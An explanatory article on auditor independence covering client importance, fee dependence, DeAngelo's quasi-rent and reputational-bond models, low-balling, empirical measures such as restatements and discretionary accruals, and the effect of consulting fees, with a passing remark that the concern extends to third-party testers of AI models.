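# Client importance, fee dependence and auditor independence

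## How audits are bought and what independence means

A company that sells shares to the public has to publish accounts, and it pays an outside accounting firm, the auditor, to examine them and give an opinion on whether they are reliable. Client importance is how much one client matters to an auditor, usually measured as that client's share of the fees of an audit firm, one of its offices or one of its partners. Fee dependence means that an auditor gets much of its income from a single client, and it could lose that income if it gives an opinion the client dislikes. Accounting researchers have argued since the early 1980s about how much this matters in practice, and the same concern now applies to the outside organisations that test advanced AI models for the companies that build them.

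### Who hires, pays and dismisses the auditor

In 1978, the US Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities named corporate management as the "present buyer" of an audit (quoted in Simunic and Stein, 1986, *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*). Managers also prepare the accounts, which show how well they have run the company. The people who rely on the auditor's report are mostly outsiders, such as shareholders, prospective shareholders and banks. They do not negotiate the fee and never see the audit work. The US Supreme Court described the auditor as taking on "a public responsibility transcending any employment relationship with the client" (quoted in POGO's *Accounting's Big Lie*).

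In July 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which directed the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to take the choice of auditor away from managers. The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003) put that part of the Act into effect by giving the choice to the audit committee, a small group of directors from the company's board. The SEC reasoned that an auditor who sees management as an employer with the power to hire, fire and set pay may lack the incentive to raise concerns.

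The eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees* shows the rule still in force as of June 2026. The audit committee appoints the auditor, sets its pay, decides whether to keep it and resolves its disagreements with management over the accounts. The auditor reports directly to the committee. Committee members may not accept consulting or advisory fees from the company beyond their pay as directors, and the company must fund the auditor at the level the committee considers appropriate. Shareholders may vote on the choice of auditor, but if the company proposes one to them, the committee must choose which one to propose. The SEC added that the power to retain an auditor includes the power to dismiss one, and that the committee has final authority over audit fees.

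The rule moves the decision from one part of the company to another. The company still pays the auditor, and an auditor that loses the committee's confidence still loses the client. The SEC acknowledged that the committee also gets much of its information from management. Commenters told the SEC that some countries go further, with rules that only a court can remove an auditor or that the government selects the auditor for certain companies.

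Managers gain from hiring an auditor whom outsiders believe, because investors who distrust a company's figures will pay less for its shares. Simunic and Stein point to companies that leave a local accounting firm for a well-known national one when they first sell securities to the public. The interests of the company paying for the audit and the investors relying on it conflict later, when the auditor has found something specific that management would rather not publish. The company may then want leniency on that matter, even if it wants a strict auditor in general.

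### Discovering a breach and reporting it

Most research on the subject starts from a definition that the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo gave in 1981. Audit quality, in her account, is the "market assessed joint probability" that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. In symbols:

P(discover and report) = P(discover) × P(report, given discovery)

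The probability that an auditor finds a breach depends on its skill and effort. Independence is the probability that it reports a breach it has found. Audit quality is the product of the two. Suppose an auditor finds 80% of the breaches in its clients' books and reports 90% of those it finds. Its audit quality is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If pressure from an important client cuts the reporting rate to 50%, quality for that client falls to 40%, although the auditor is as skilled as before. A less skilled auditor that finds 40% of breaches and reports every one also scores 40%. An investor who later learns of an error in the accounts cannot easily tell whether the auditor missed it or found it and didn't report it.

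Discovery and reporting are harder to separate in practice. An auditor anxious to keep a client can look less hard, so the probability of discovery doesn't depend only on skill. Reporting is also seldom a single public act. The auditor and finance chief usually argue over a disputed figure before publication, and the auditor may get it changed without any mention in the audit report. Beattie (2012), *Initial review of relevant academic literature*, a paper for the UK competition authority, cites Canadian survey figures on how such disputes end. The parties settled between their opening positions in 41% of cases, on the auditor's original position in 32%, and on the client's in only 4%. These figures may be less reassuring than they look, because a compromise can still leave a wrong figure in the accounts and the respondents were describing their own conduct.

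DeAngelo defines independence as a probability. Beattie lists rival definitions, including a state of mind, the ability to resist client pressure, and the ability to act with integrity and objectivity. Beattie also notes a dispute over whether independence is absolute or a matter of degree. DeAngelo's definition makes it a matter of degree, so an auditor can be somewhat less independent of one client than of another. This suits statistical work and the economic argument she built on the definition, in which an auditor weighs what it would lose if this client left (its client-specific quasi-rent) against what it stands to lose elsewhere.

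### Independence in fact and in appearance

An auditor is independent in fact if it reports what it finds despite pressure from the client, and independent in appearance if outsiders believe it can do so. US law requires both. Under the SEC's test, an accountant is independent only if he or she is capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on every issue in the engagement and a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would not conclude otherwise (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021).

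Even an honest auditor needs to appear independent, according to the SEC's *Qualifications of Accountants* (2020), because investors who do not see the auditor as independent will have less confidence in the report and the accounts. A company trying to raise money gains little from an honest opinion that nobody believes. It is hard to decide whose perception matters, because the legal test imagines an investor with all the facts, and real investors have few of them. Beattie describes a 2004 British survey in which private shareholders worried more about threats to independence than institutional shareholders did, perhaps because the institutions knew more about how audits work.

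In a 1999 study by Beattie and colleagues, British finance directors, audit partners and financial journalists rated 58 factors that might affect an auditor's independence. They considered the main threats to be the auditor's economic dependence on the client and its sale of non-audit services, meaning consulting, tax and other work for a company it also audits. They considered an audit committee the main protection. These answers are good evidence about the appearance of independence, but they don't show whether auditors with a dominant client actually hold back, since the journalists and finance directors who fear this are mostly guessing about what happens in other people's audits.

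### Firm, office and partner

Client importance is the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client, and it depends on whether the income counted is the firm's, the office's or the partner's. Suppose a company pays $2 million a year to an audit firm with revenue of $2 billion. The company supplies 0.1% of the firm's income, and losing it would hardly affect the firm. If the local office that does the work earns $20 million, the same client supplies 10% of the office's income. If the partner in charge is responsible for $4 million of fees, the client supplies half of those fees.

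Whether a client's fees should be compared with the revenue of the firm, the office or the partner depends on who makes the decision and who bears the loss. A firm's head office sets policies and procedures, and a scandal in one office can damage the whole firm's reputation. But the people who test the accounts and draft the opinion work in a particular office under a particular partner, whose standing in the firm may depend on keeping the client. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) took the local office as its unit for this kind of reason. A study that divides fees by the whole firm's revenue can find almost no dependence where a partner feels a great deal of it. A study that looks only at the partner can overstate the effect of dependence on the audit, because colleagues with no stake in the client may review the opinion.

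Researchers also have to choose whether the numerator is only the audit fee or everything the client pays. In countries where companies do not disclose the partner's name, researchers cannot calculate the partner-level share from public data.

### What researchers measure instead

Nobody outside the audit can see what an auditor found and decided to leave out. To study independence in fact, researchers therefore rely on public evidence from the audit, and four kinds recur throughout this literature.

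A going-concern opinion is an audit report stating substantial doubt that the company can stay in business for the coming year. Of the four measures, it comes closest to DeAngelo's definition of independence, because the auditor alone decides whether to issue the warning and the client nearly always wants to avoid it. But it is informative only for companies in financial trouble, and a warning is not necessarily a mistake if the company then survives.

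Discretionary accruals, also called abnormal accruals, are the measure audit researchers use most, according to Beattie. Accounts record income when a company earns it and costs when it incurs them, regardless of when cash changes hands, and accruals are the entries that account for the difference. Many of them rest on estimates. Suppose a company reports a profit of $3 million in a year when its operations brought in $2 million of cash, so its total accruals are $1 million. Customers owe it $10 million. In earlier years management assumed that 5% of such debts would go bad, and at that rate this year's cost would be $500,000. This year it assumes 2%, or $200,000, which raises profit by $300,000 without bringing in any more cash.

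Researchers cannot see that decision, so they have to infer it. The Jones model of 1991, one of the earliest methods, predicts a company's normal accruals from the change in its revenue and from its property, plant and equipment, all scaled by total assets. If the model predicts $700,000 for this company and the actual figure is $1 million, the researcher records the remaining $300,000 as discretionary. A large discretionary figure suggests that managers stretched their estimates and that the auditor let them. But the customers may really have become more reliable, or the model may fit this type of business badly. The measure is popular because it covers nearly every company, but it is noisy for any one of them.

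Restatements are corrections to accounts a company has already published. A restatement of a serious error shows that the original audit failed to stop it, without requiring a model of what normal accounts look like. Counts of restatements omit undiscovered errors, and some restatements correct innocent mistakes or apply a new accounting standard to past years.

Enforcement cases are actions by a regulator, in the United States mainly the SEC, over false accounts or bad audits. Investigators often have access to documents that no researcher could get, so a case usually points to a real problem. But enforcement also misses a great deal. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the SEC charged the auditor in 93 of 533 cases of misrepresented accounts, or 17%. As they note, auditors are unlikely to be complicit in every case, so nobody knows what the right percentage would be. The SEC was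 also significantly less likely to charge one of the largest audit firms, which could reflect better auditing or a regulator's reluctance to take on a powerful opponent. Either way, a clean enforcement record is weak evidence of independence.

Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2021), in *Measuring Audit Quality*, tested how well common measures of audit quality match specific complaints about audits. They collected allegations from 141 SEC enforcement cases and from 153 shareholder lawsuits that courts had not dismissed. Lack of independence from the client was among the most frequent allegations, with 122 cases. They then tested 14 measures against the six most common allegations. The comparison group was companies whose managers had faced enforcement or lawsuits but whose auditors had not. When all the measures were included in one statistical model, restatements still predicted all six allegations,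 while total accruals, a cruder version of discretionary accruals, predicted one.

That is a fair argument for giving restatements more weight than accruals when the two conflict, but it is weakened by the fact that a restatement itself draws lawyers and regulators to a company. Using other troubled companies as the comparison group only partly corrects for this. Nearly all the cases also ended in settlements, so the allegations remain unproven.

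Even inspecting auditors' files does not settle how good audits are. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US body that inspects audits of listed companies, has reported deficiencies in 46% of inspected audits, a rate its chair called "unacceptably high". *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the market value that companies lost around the disclosure of material restatements, about 2.5 basis points (0.025%) of average annual market value, and concludes that audit opinions are very accurate. Both findings can be true, since an auditor can gather too little evidence for accounts that happen to be right. However, the restatement figure includes only errors that came to light.

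All of these measures are also harder to interpret in studies of client importance, because companies are not matched with auditors at random. Beattie points out that large companies tend to hire large audit firms. An office's most important client is usually a big company, and big companies tend to have better accounting staff, steadier earnings and more analysts reading their reports. Its accounts may look cleaner for those reasons alone. A study that finds fewer discretionary accruals among important clients has to rule out these explanations before crediting the auditor.

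## Client-specific quasi-rents and the bond of other clients

In *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation* (1981), DeAngelo measured the auditor's stake in a client by the client-specific quasi-rent, which is the fee minus the costs the auditor would avoid if the client left. Those costs include what the auditor's staff could have earned on the next-best client. A large quasi-rent gives the auditor a reason to give way in a dispute with that client. In *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981), DeAngelo argued that the quasi-rents from other clients give the auditor a reason to hold firm, because it could lose those too if its leniency became known.

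### How an incumbent auditor earns a quasi-rent

Replacing an auditor costs both the company and the new auditor money. The new auditor has to learn how the company's business and accounting system work and where errors usually arise. The company's staff have to run a selection process and answer questions that the old auditor no longer needed to ask. The incumbent already knows the company, so each year it can charge somewhat more than the audit costs it before the company would save money by switching.

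Barua, Lennox and Raghunandan (2019), in *Are audit fees discounted in initial year audit engagements?*, describe DeAngelo's model as a perfectly competitive audit market in which companies find it costly to switch. A simple reconstruction of it needs four quantities:

- A is the cost of doing the audit each year.
- K is the extra start-up cost that a new auditor bears in its first year.
- S is the cost to the company of switching auditors.
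- r is the yearly interest rate.

Assume also that all auditors have the same costs, that the company will need an audit every year, and that nobody can make binding promises about future fees. Call the fee for a new auditor's first audit F1 and the fee for each later audit F.

A company that stays with its auditor pays F this year. If it leaves, it pays F1 to the new auditor and bears the switching cost S, and from next year it pays F again. The later years are the same either way, so the incumbent can raise its fee until

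F = F1 + S

Auditors who want the client bid against each other until the winner expects no profit over the whole relationship. The winner's first-year result is F1 − (A + K). From the second year it earns F − A every year, and the present value of that income is (F − A)/r. Competition therefore gives

F1 − (A + K) + (F − A)/r = 0

Putting F − S in place of F1 and rearranging gives the yearly quasi-rent:

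F − A = r(K + S)/(1 + r)

Suppose the audit costs $100,000 a year, a new auditor's start-up cost is $40,000, the company's switching cost is $20,000 and the interest rate is 10%. The yearly quasi-rent is 0.1 × 60,000/1.1, or about $5,500, so the continuing fee is about $105,500. A new auditor charges about $85,500 for its first audit and spends $140,000 on it, losing about $54,500 that year. The quasi-rents from later years, discounted at 10%, equal that loss.

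The quasi-rent is only about 5% of the fee in this example, but an auditor who loses the client loses the quasi-rents from all future years at once. Just before the audit begins, keeping the client is worth K + S, or $60,000, whatever the interest rate. This is the total cost of replacing the incumbent, and it depends on how hard the company is for a new auditor to learn and how much trouble the change causes the company. Two clients paying the same fee can therefore be worth very different amounts to their auditors. Researchers who measure client importance by fees miss this difference.

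### Why low-balling follows from quasi-rents

Charging $85,500 for work that costs $140,000 is low-balling, or pricing a first audit below cost because the auditor expects to earn quasi-rents in later years. US legislators and regulators have worried since at least 1977 that an auditor that starts at a loss will go easy on the company so it can stay long enough to earn the money back.

DeAngelo held that the temptation comes from the future quasi-rents rather than the first-year loss. By the second year that loss is a sunk cost, meaning that no decision can undo it. An auditor that acquired the same client for nothing, perhaps by inheriting it from a retiring colleague, would lose the same $54,500 of future income if the client left, and so would face the same temptation. Auditors low-ball when they compete for these quasi-rents. Barua and colleagues make the same criticism of the regulators'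 argument, which they say has no basis in rational economic behaviour.

People do not always ignore sunk costs. A partner who won a client at a loss may have promised colleagues that it would become profitable, and may feel more pressure to keep it than a partner who inherited the client. A very low fee could also tempt an auditor to skip necessary work in the first year, making it less likely to discover a breach even if it would willingly report one.

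If DeAngelo is right, banning low-balling could make matters worse by raising quasi-rents. Suppose a regulator required the first fee to cover the first year's full cost of $140,000. A company that left its auditor would then pay $140,000 plus $20,000 in switching costs, so the incumbent could charge up to $160,000 a year for work costing $100,000. Its yearly quasi-rent would rise from $5,500 to as much as $60,000. In practice, new auditors would probably find other ways to compete, such as doing extra work for free, so the true increase would be smaller. China's Ministry of Finance issued rules against first-year discounts in 2010, according to Barua and colleagues. In the model, rules that make it harder to change auditors also raise the quasi-rent. Doubling the switching cost to $40,000 would raise it from $5,500 to about $7,300 a year.

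Future income from a client can also make the auditor more honest if the people it would deceive can dismiss it. *Low balling, legal liability and auditor independence* (Lee and Gu, 1998) models a company in which the manager can pay the auditor to mislead the owner. It concludes that low-balling combined with legal liability is efficient in that setting. The intuition is that an auditor that accepted a loss to get the job would lose future income if the owner caught it colluding. If the manager effectively controls the appointment, the same income gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The US rule that audit committees appoint the auditor should move companies towards the owner-controlled case, if the committee acts for the shareholders in practice.

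### Evidence on first fees and switching

In the simple model, the first fee is lower than later fees by exactly the company's switching cost. For a long time the evidence seemed consistent with this. Barua and colleagues surveyed 34 studies published between 2011 and 2018 and found that 27 reported a significant discount in the year a company changed auditors.

Barua and colleagues then showed that most of these studies had measured the fee wrongly. Companies usually change auditors partway through the year, after the old auditor has reviewed at least one set of quarterly accounts. US companies only have to disclose the fee of the auditor that signs the annual opinion, so the published first-year fee often pays for only part of a year's work. In 62% of 3,102 first-year audits between 2004 and 2015, the company disclosed only the new auditor's fee. When the researchers corrected for the missing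 months, the discount disappeared, and the average company paid more in the year of the change. Some companies may still have received discounts, but the researchers found no link between a low first fee and worse audits, as measured by restatements, going-concern opinions, opinions on internal controls or abnormal accruals.

This is good evidence against a general first-year discount but weaker evidence against quasi-rents, because the data included fees but not costs. Suppose the new auditor in the example charged $110,000 for the first audit and $103,000 a year afterwards. The data would show a first-year premium, but the auditor would still have lost $30,000 in the first year and would be earning it back at $3,000 a year. As the incumbent, it would be charging less than it could, perhaps because the company bargains well.

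Quasi-rents can also exist without low-balling if competition is imperfect. Chan (1999), in *"Low-Balling" and Efficiency in a Two-Period Specialization Model of Auditing Competition*, modelled auditors that specialise in particular kinds of client. A specialist can audit companies in its field more cheaply than its rivals, and start-up costs widen that advantage. The specialist therefore has some power over prices and does not have to give up all its future profits in its first bid.

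Other researchers have looked for quasi-rents in the fees themselves. A fee premium is the part of a fee that a statistical model can't explain from the client's size, complexity and risk. It could be profit or the cost of extra work that the researcher can't see. If it were profit, rivals should bid it away when the company changes auditors. *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?* (2018) reports that Doogar and colleagues found in 2015 that premiums mostly survive such a change, which suggests that they are largely costs. A high fee is therefore a poor sign that an auditor has a lot to lose.

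The size of switching costs is also in some doubt. *Switching costs*, a paper by the UK Competition Commission, used case studies of companies and did not find a significant monetary cost to holding a tender, which is a formal competition for the audit. But a tender is only one part of a switch, and a company can also suffer losses that are never invoiced. It gives up the advantages of a long relationship, which the Commission listed as including confidence in the auditor's suggestions for the business. It may also have to stop buying other services from the firm it appoints as auditor.

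The length of audit relationships is consistent with incumbency becoming valuable, but doesn't prove it. Antle, Griffin and colleagues (1997), in *An Economic Analysis of Auditor Independence*, cite 1988 estimates by Daniel Levinthal and Mark Fichman, who found that the yearly chance of a relationship ending rises for four years and then falls. It may fall because auditor and client have built up something worth keeping by then, or because the badly matched pairs have already separated.

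The last year of a relationship offers a more direct test, because an auditor that expects to lose the client has no quasi-rent left to protect. Aier, Jones and colleagues, in *An Examination of the Terminal Year in an Auditor-Client Relationship*, found that outgoing auditors were more likely to issue going-concern opinions and adverse opinions on internal controls, and to charge higher fees, in their final year. They suggest that outgoing auditors gain bargaining power. DeAngelo's theory predicts this, but the cause could run the other way, because companies dismiss auditors who give them bad news and auditors drop troubled clients that have become too risky.

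### The other clients as a bond

Quasi-rents give an auditor a reason to give way to each client, but DeAngelo's second paper explains why many auditors might not. Companies pay for an audit partly because investors and lenders will believe it. If an auditor protects one client and the public finds out, its opinions become less valuable to its other clients, and some of them will leave. Simunic and Stein describe the total quasi-rents in DeAngelo's theory as a "collateral bond", like money that a contractor deposits and forfeits if it breaks its promise. A large firm has more clients and therefore a larger bond, so DeAngelo concluded that larger firms should be more independent.

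Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, gave a general version of this idea for ordinary products. They showed that the prospect of repeat business keeps a seller honest only if its price is far enough above cost that the future profit it would lose by cheating exceeds what it would gain. Customers who receive bad goods stop buying, but in auditing the paying customer benefits from the cheating and the victims are investors. The bond therefore works only if investors' distrust makes other companies unwilling to keep the auditor.

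DeAngelo's reasoning can take the form of an inequality. The version here is a reconstruction, and it adds legal penalties and partial losses of business. Giving way to a client pays if

d × V(client) > p × (λ × V(others) + L)

- V is the present value of future quasi-rents, either from the client in dispute or from all the others together.
- d is how much giving way raises the chance of keeping the client.
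- p is the chance that the public discovers the problem and learns that the auditor knew.
- λ is the share of its other business that the auditor would then lose.
- L is the cost of lawsuits, fines and other penalties.

In the simplest case, an auditor has n equally valuable clients, giving way to one is certain to keep it, exposure would lose the auditor all the others, and there are no penalties (d = λ = 1 and L = 0). The auditor gains V by giving way and risks (n − 1) × V, so the auditor does better financially by staying honest if p, the chance of exposure, is greater than 1/(n − 1). This threshold is about 1% for an auditor with 100 clients and about 11% for an auditor with 10.

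The threshold moves a great deal when these assumptions change:

| Assumptions | Chance of exposure needed with 10 clients | With 100 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest case | 11.1% | 1.0% |
| Giving way raises the chance of keeping the client by only 30 percentage points | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Exposure costs one-fifth of other business | 55.6% | 5.1% |
| Exposure costs one-fifth of other business, plus penalties worth 20 times the client's quasi-rents | 4.6% | 2.5% |

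For clients of unequal value, let s be the disputed client's share of all the auditor's quasi-rents. In the simplest case, the chance of exposure, p, must then be greater than s/(1 − s). *Does Size Matter?* gives some realistic shares, using clients' sales as a proxy for fees. The largest client of each of the five biggest US audit firms supplied less than 0.2% of the firm's total, so a 0.2% chance of exposure would be enough for the whole firm. But the average client supplied about 8% of its local office's total, which raises the threshold to almost 9%. If a partner gets half of his or her quasi-rents from one client, exposure would have to be certain, and above half, the threat of losing other clients cannot by itself keep the auditor honest.

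Penalties can then deter leniency where the bond cannot, and they tend to be larger for larger clients. *Does Size Matter?* points out that a claim for a 10% fall in General Motors' market value would have exceeded the yearly worldwide revenue of any of the five firms. If penalties are 20 times a client's quasi-rents, a 5% chance of exposure deters leniency even for an auditor with no other clients. A large client therefore raises both sides of the inequality, so the theory does not settle whether auditors will treat it more leniently or more strictly.

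An auditor can't lose more than it owns, though, so a small firm may treat an enormous claim much like any other claim that would bankrupt it. Antle and colleagues report that litigation contributed to the 1990 bankruptcy of Laventhol & Horwath, once the seventh-largest US accounting firm, and that the six largest firms spent more than $1 billion on judgments, settlements and legal defence in 1993.

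Antle and colleagues also argue that any threat to a firm's independence endangers all its audit revenue, which came to more than $6 billion for the six largest firms in 1996. That overstates the bond, because a firm that loses its clients also sheds most of its costs. If quasi-rents were about 5% of fees, as in the earlier example, the six firms would have had roughly $310 million a year at stake. The researchers wrote for the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, which was then arguing that existing incentives were enough to keep auditors independent. Using total revenue instead of quasi-rents helped their sponsor's case, though their reasoning still deserves attention.

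### What has to be true for the bond to work

The chance of exposure is probably the weakest part of the bond. A misstatement has to come to light, and somebody then has to show that the auditor knew about it. An auditor can usually say that it missed the problem, which is embarrassing but much less damaging than having known. Suppose 30% of misstatements surfaced and the auditor took the blame for 17% of those, the rate at which the SEC charged auditors in the cases that Kedia and colleagues studied. Then p, the chance of exposure, would be about 5%. In the simplest case, that is more than enough to deter a firm with 100 equal clients but far too little to deter one with 10. The real figure is unknown, partly because private lawsuits and press reports also expose auditors.

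For the bond to work, other clients must also want an auditor with a good reputation. Simunic and Stein cite a 1985 survey of 881 small, closely held US companies, of which 132 had bought an audit voluntarily. About 57% of those 132 said their main reason was to make their accounts more credible to outsiders. More recently, an essay in Mert's doctoral thesis, written with Angela Pettinicchio, found that companies prefer auditors that do better in inspections by the US audit regulator, though the wider evidence on how clients respond to inspection reports is mixed. Evidence that companies generally prefer better auditors doesn't show how many would leave after a scandal. Leaving costs them S, and multinationals may have few alternatives if only the largest firms can audit them.

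Some companies would even be attracted by a reputation for leniency. Simunic and Stein imagine managers who want an audit with almost no credibility but can't find one to buy. They also argue that outsiders judge an audit by the firm's name because they can't see the work, so a firm has one level of credibility at a time and cannot sell strict audits to some clients and lenient ones to others. That supports DeAngelo's bond, because a scandal at one client then lowers the value of every opinion the firm signs. But the scandal has to become public, and until it does, the firm can be lenient with one client and keep its reputation with the rest.

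The bond argument also assumes that clients make their demands separately. Suppose 50 of an auditor's 100 clients are in the same industry and all want the same generous treatment of a doubtful kind of revenue. The auditor is then making one decision about half its business, and its threshold rises from 1% to 100%, although no single client is important.

For other clients to act as a bond, the person making the decision must also bear the loss, and a partner who depends on one client may care little about colleagues' clients. According to *Audit-Firm Profitability* (Chen, Elemes and colleagues, 2022), partners' pay depends at least partly on the profits of the national or international firm, which gives each partner a stake in everyone else's clients. But that stake is small in a firm with hundreds of partners, and a partner's share of the damage may still be less than the loss from losing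 a personal client. Reputation can also suffer locally. *Does Size Matter?* cites a 1990 study by Wilson and Grimlund, which found that offices linked to audits the SEC considered deficient had more trouble keeping and attracting clients than the firm's other offices. The office that makes the decision thus bears more than an equal share of the loss.

Finally, the company's threat to leave must be believable. Magee and Tseng (1990), in *Audit Pricing and Independence*, argued that quasi-rents threaten independence only under limited conditions, in particular when auditors disagree about the right treatment of the disputed item. A company gains nothing by dismissing its auditor if every other auditor would also reject its figure, as honest auditors would if a sale were invented. But auditors can disagree about an estimate of how many customers will fail to pay, where one competent auditor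 might accept 2% and another insist on 5%. On this view, the danger is greatest where accounting standards leave the most room for judgement.

The model also suggests that the auditor could weaken the threat by cutting its fee. If the incumbent charges the highest fee it can without losing the client, the company is indifferent between staying and leaving, so it could carry out its threat without losing anything. But the auditor would rather keep the client at any fee above $100,000 than lose it, so it can offer a cut of up to $5,500 a year instead of a concession on the accounts. A lower fee will satisfy a company that is mainly unhappy about price, but it will do little for managers whose bonuses depend on reporting a higher profit.

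### Criticism of the theory and evidence from audit-firm profits

Simunic and Stein called DeAngelo's argument "essentially mechanistic". In their view, it depends on the assumptions that auditing a company costs less as the auditor learns about it and that auditors bid competitively for new clients. They objected that nobody had shown a significant learning effect in auditing. They also thought DeAngelo paid too little attention to why companies want different levels of audit quality, and they found the connection between the size of the bond and the chance of discovering a breach very vague.

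The objection about learning is less damaging than it looks, because quasi-rents depend on K + S. A company that finds switching troublesome can give its auditor a quasi-rent even if a new auditor has nothing to learn. With K at zero and S at $20,000, the yearly quasi-rent in the example would still be about $1,800. A second audit of a large company also seems unlikely to take as much work as the first, although this is an assumption about costs that few outsiders can check.

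The criticism about discovery is stronger. The bond explains why an auditor might report a problem it has already found, but it gives a less obvious reason to look for one, because an auditor that never finds a problem can't be caught hiding it. An auditor with a big reputation might search harder to avoid the embarrassment of missing a fraud, or it might prefer not to know. DeAngelo's claim that large firms produce better audits depends on both discovery and reporting, and the bond argument is convincing mainly for reporting.

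Early attempts to test that claim were inconclusive. If investors believed the largest audit firms were better, share prices should rise when a company moves to one and fall when it leaves. Simunic and Stein describe a 1983 study by Nichols and Smith of 51 US companies that made such changes. Prices moved in the expected directions, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. Studies of whether the largest firms charged more had conflicting results. In all of this work, firm size could reflect better training or more specialised staff as easily as a larger bond.

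Recent UK data come closer to measuring the bond because British audit firms above a certain size must publish their accounts. Chen and colleagues linked the accounts of 58 UK audit firms from 2008 to 2020 to those of their clients. Clients of more profitable firms had smaller discretionary accruals and fewer restatements. More profitable firms were also more likely to issue qualified opinions, in which the auditor objects to part of the accounts, and disclosed more of the risks they had found. Neither revenue nor costs alone showed a consistent relationship with these outcomes. This fits DeAngelo's theory fairly well, since quasi-rents are revenue minus avoidable costs.

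The relationship was generally stronger for large, influential clients. If profitable firms were protecting the clients that earned them the most, it should be weaker for those clients. Chen and colleagues think such clients expose the firm to more reputational damage, so a firm with more to lose takes more care. The result held when they followed the same clients and audit firms over time, which rules out explanations based on permanent differences between them.

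Profitability could also produce the same pattern in other ways. A profitable firm can hire better staff and buy better technology, which Chen and colleagues give as one of their two main explanations. Such a firm would discover more breaches even if it were no more willing to report them. Reported profit is also an imperfect measure of quasi-rents because it includes consulting income and, in a partnership, what the partners earn for their own work, part of which they could earn elsewhere.

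The UK data show a problem with measuring client importance by fees. The profitability of the four largest firms rose with the size and complexity of their clients, while smaller firms were more profitable when they served smaller, private companies. A big client may therefore supply a larger share of a Big Four firm's quasi-rents than of its fees, while the reverse may be true for a big client of a small firm. Two clients that each pay 10% of their auditor's fees could give their auditors quite different incentives to keep them.

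## Fees for consulting and other non-audit services

An auditor can earn quasi-rents from any work it does for a client, and by 2000 many US companies were buying tax advice, computer systems and management consulting from the firm that audited them. Companies' use of these non-audit services grew by 26% a year between 1993 and 1999, compared with 9% for audits, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*. Congress first considered limiting these services in the 1970s and banned several in 2002. Studies from around that time reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they measured the auditor's dependence in different ways.

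### Extra income and extra knowledge

Consulting work makes a client more valuable to its auditor. In the simplest version of DeAngelo's bond, a 1% chance of exposure was enough to keep an auditor with 100 equal clients honest. If one client also buys consulting that triples its value, the threshold for that client rises to about 3%. Habib (2012), in *Non-Audit Service Fees and Financial Reporting Quality*, cites the SEC's concern that consulting earns higher margins than auditing. If it does, a dollar of consulting fees creates more dependence than a dollar of audit fees. Consulting also lets managers threaten an auditor less visibly, because a company can cancel a consulting contract without outsiders noticing, while dismissing an auditor attracts attention.

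Consulting for an audit client can improve the audit. A firm that designed a client's stock-control system knows where the client's records are likely to go wrong, and its auditors can use that knowledge. Accounting researchers call this a knowledge spillover. In DeAngelo's terms, the spillover makes the auditor more likely to discover a breach, while the extra income makes the auditor less likely to report it.

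These effects can cancel out. Suppose consulting raises the share of breaches an auditor finds from 80% to 90%, but cuts the share of found breaches it reports from 90% to 80%. Audit quality, measured as the share of all breaches that are both found and reported, is 72% in both cases. A finding of no link between consulting fees and poor accounts is therefore consistent with either two large effects or none.

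The knowledge an audit firm gains from consulting can increase its dependence on the client. In a 1984 passage that Habib quotes, Dan Simunic pointed out that the firm may keep as profit some of the savings from doing both the audit and the consulting. Its knowledge then makes the client worth more to it than to any rival, which gives it a quasi-rent to protect. Simunic thought the size of this threat to independence depended on how strongly audit firms competed.

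### The first fee disclosures and earnings management

In November 2000 the SEC adopted a rule, effective February 5, 2001, requiring listed companies to publish what they paid their auditors. Companies separately reported audit fees, fees for designing and installing financial information systems, and all other fees. When it wrote the rule, the SEC had figures suggesting that about a quarter of audit clients bought non-audit services and that these services supplied 10% of the five largest firms' revenue. The first filings showed that more than 95% of companies bought non-audit services, which made up about half of what the average company paid its auditor.

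The fee categories were rough. "All other fees" combined tax advice with management consulting, although the two may affect an audit quite differently. Skantz and Dickins (2005) found that people sorted the same services into different categories even in a controlled exercise, where they had no reason to make the figures look better. All participants agreed on the category for only three services.

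*The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) used these disclosures for the first large test. It used filings from 3,074 non-financial companies, collected between February 5 and June 15, 2001. Its main measure was the fee ratio, which is non-audit fees divided by all fees the company paid its auditor. It also ranked each company's fees against those of the auditor's other clients.

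The researchers then looked for signs that managers had adjusted their profits. One sign was meeting analysts' profit forecasts exactly or beating them by a single cent per share. Without manipulation, companies with high non-audit fees should land just above or just below the forecast about as often as companies with low fees. But companies with high fees were more likely to meet or just beat the forecast, and less likely to fall just short. In an early version of the study, moving a typical company from the lowest quarter of fee ratios to the highest raised its chance of meeting or just beating the forecast by 8%.

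Companies that bought more non-audit services also had larger discretionary accruals, whether these raised or lowered profit. But buying more of these services was not linked to another sign of manipulation, a small increase in profit over the previous year. Karen Nelson told MIT Sloan Management Review that investors in that period cared more about forecasts than about growth. Her explanation is plausible, but she gave it after the test had failed.

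The study covered a single year, and companies that buy a lot of consulting differ from other companies. A company that is growing fast or reorganising may need more advice and also have larger accruals, even if its auditor is strict. Reynolds, Deis and Francis (2004) controlled for asset growth and found no significant link between the fee ratio and discretionary accruals in 2,507 companies.

### Fee ratios and fee levels

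The fee ratio measures how much of a client's fees come from non-audit work, which is a different thing from how much the auditor depends on that client. Suppose two companies use the same audit office, which has a yearly income of $40 million:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Audit fee | $100,000 | $6 million |
| Non-audit fees | $300,000 | $2 million |
| Non-audit share of fees | 75% | 25% |
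| Total fees | $400,000 | $8 million |
| Share of the office's income | 1% | 20% |

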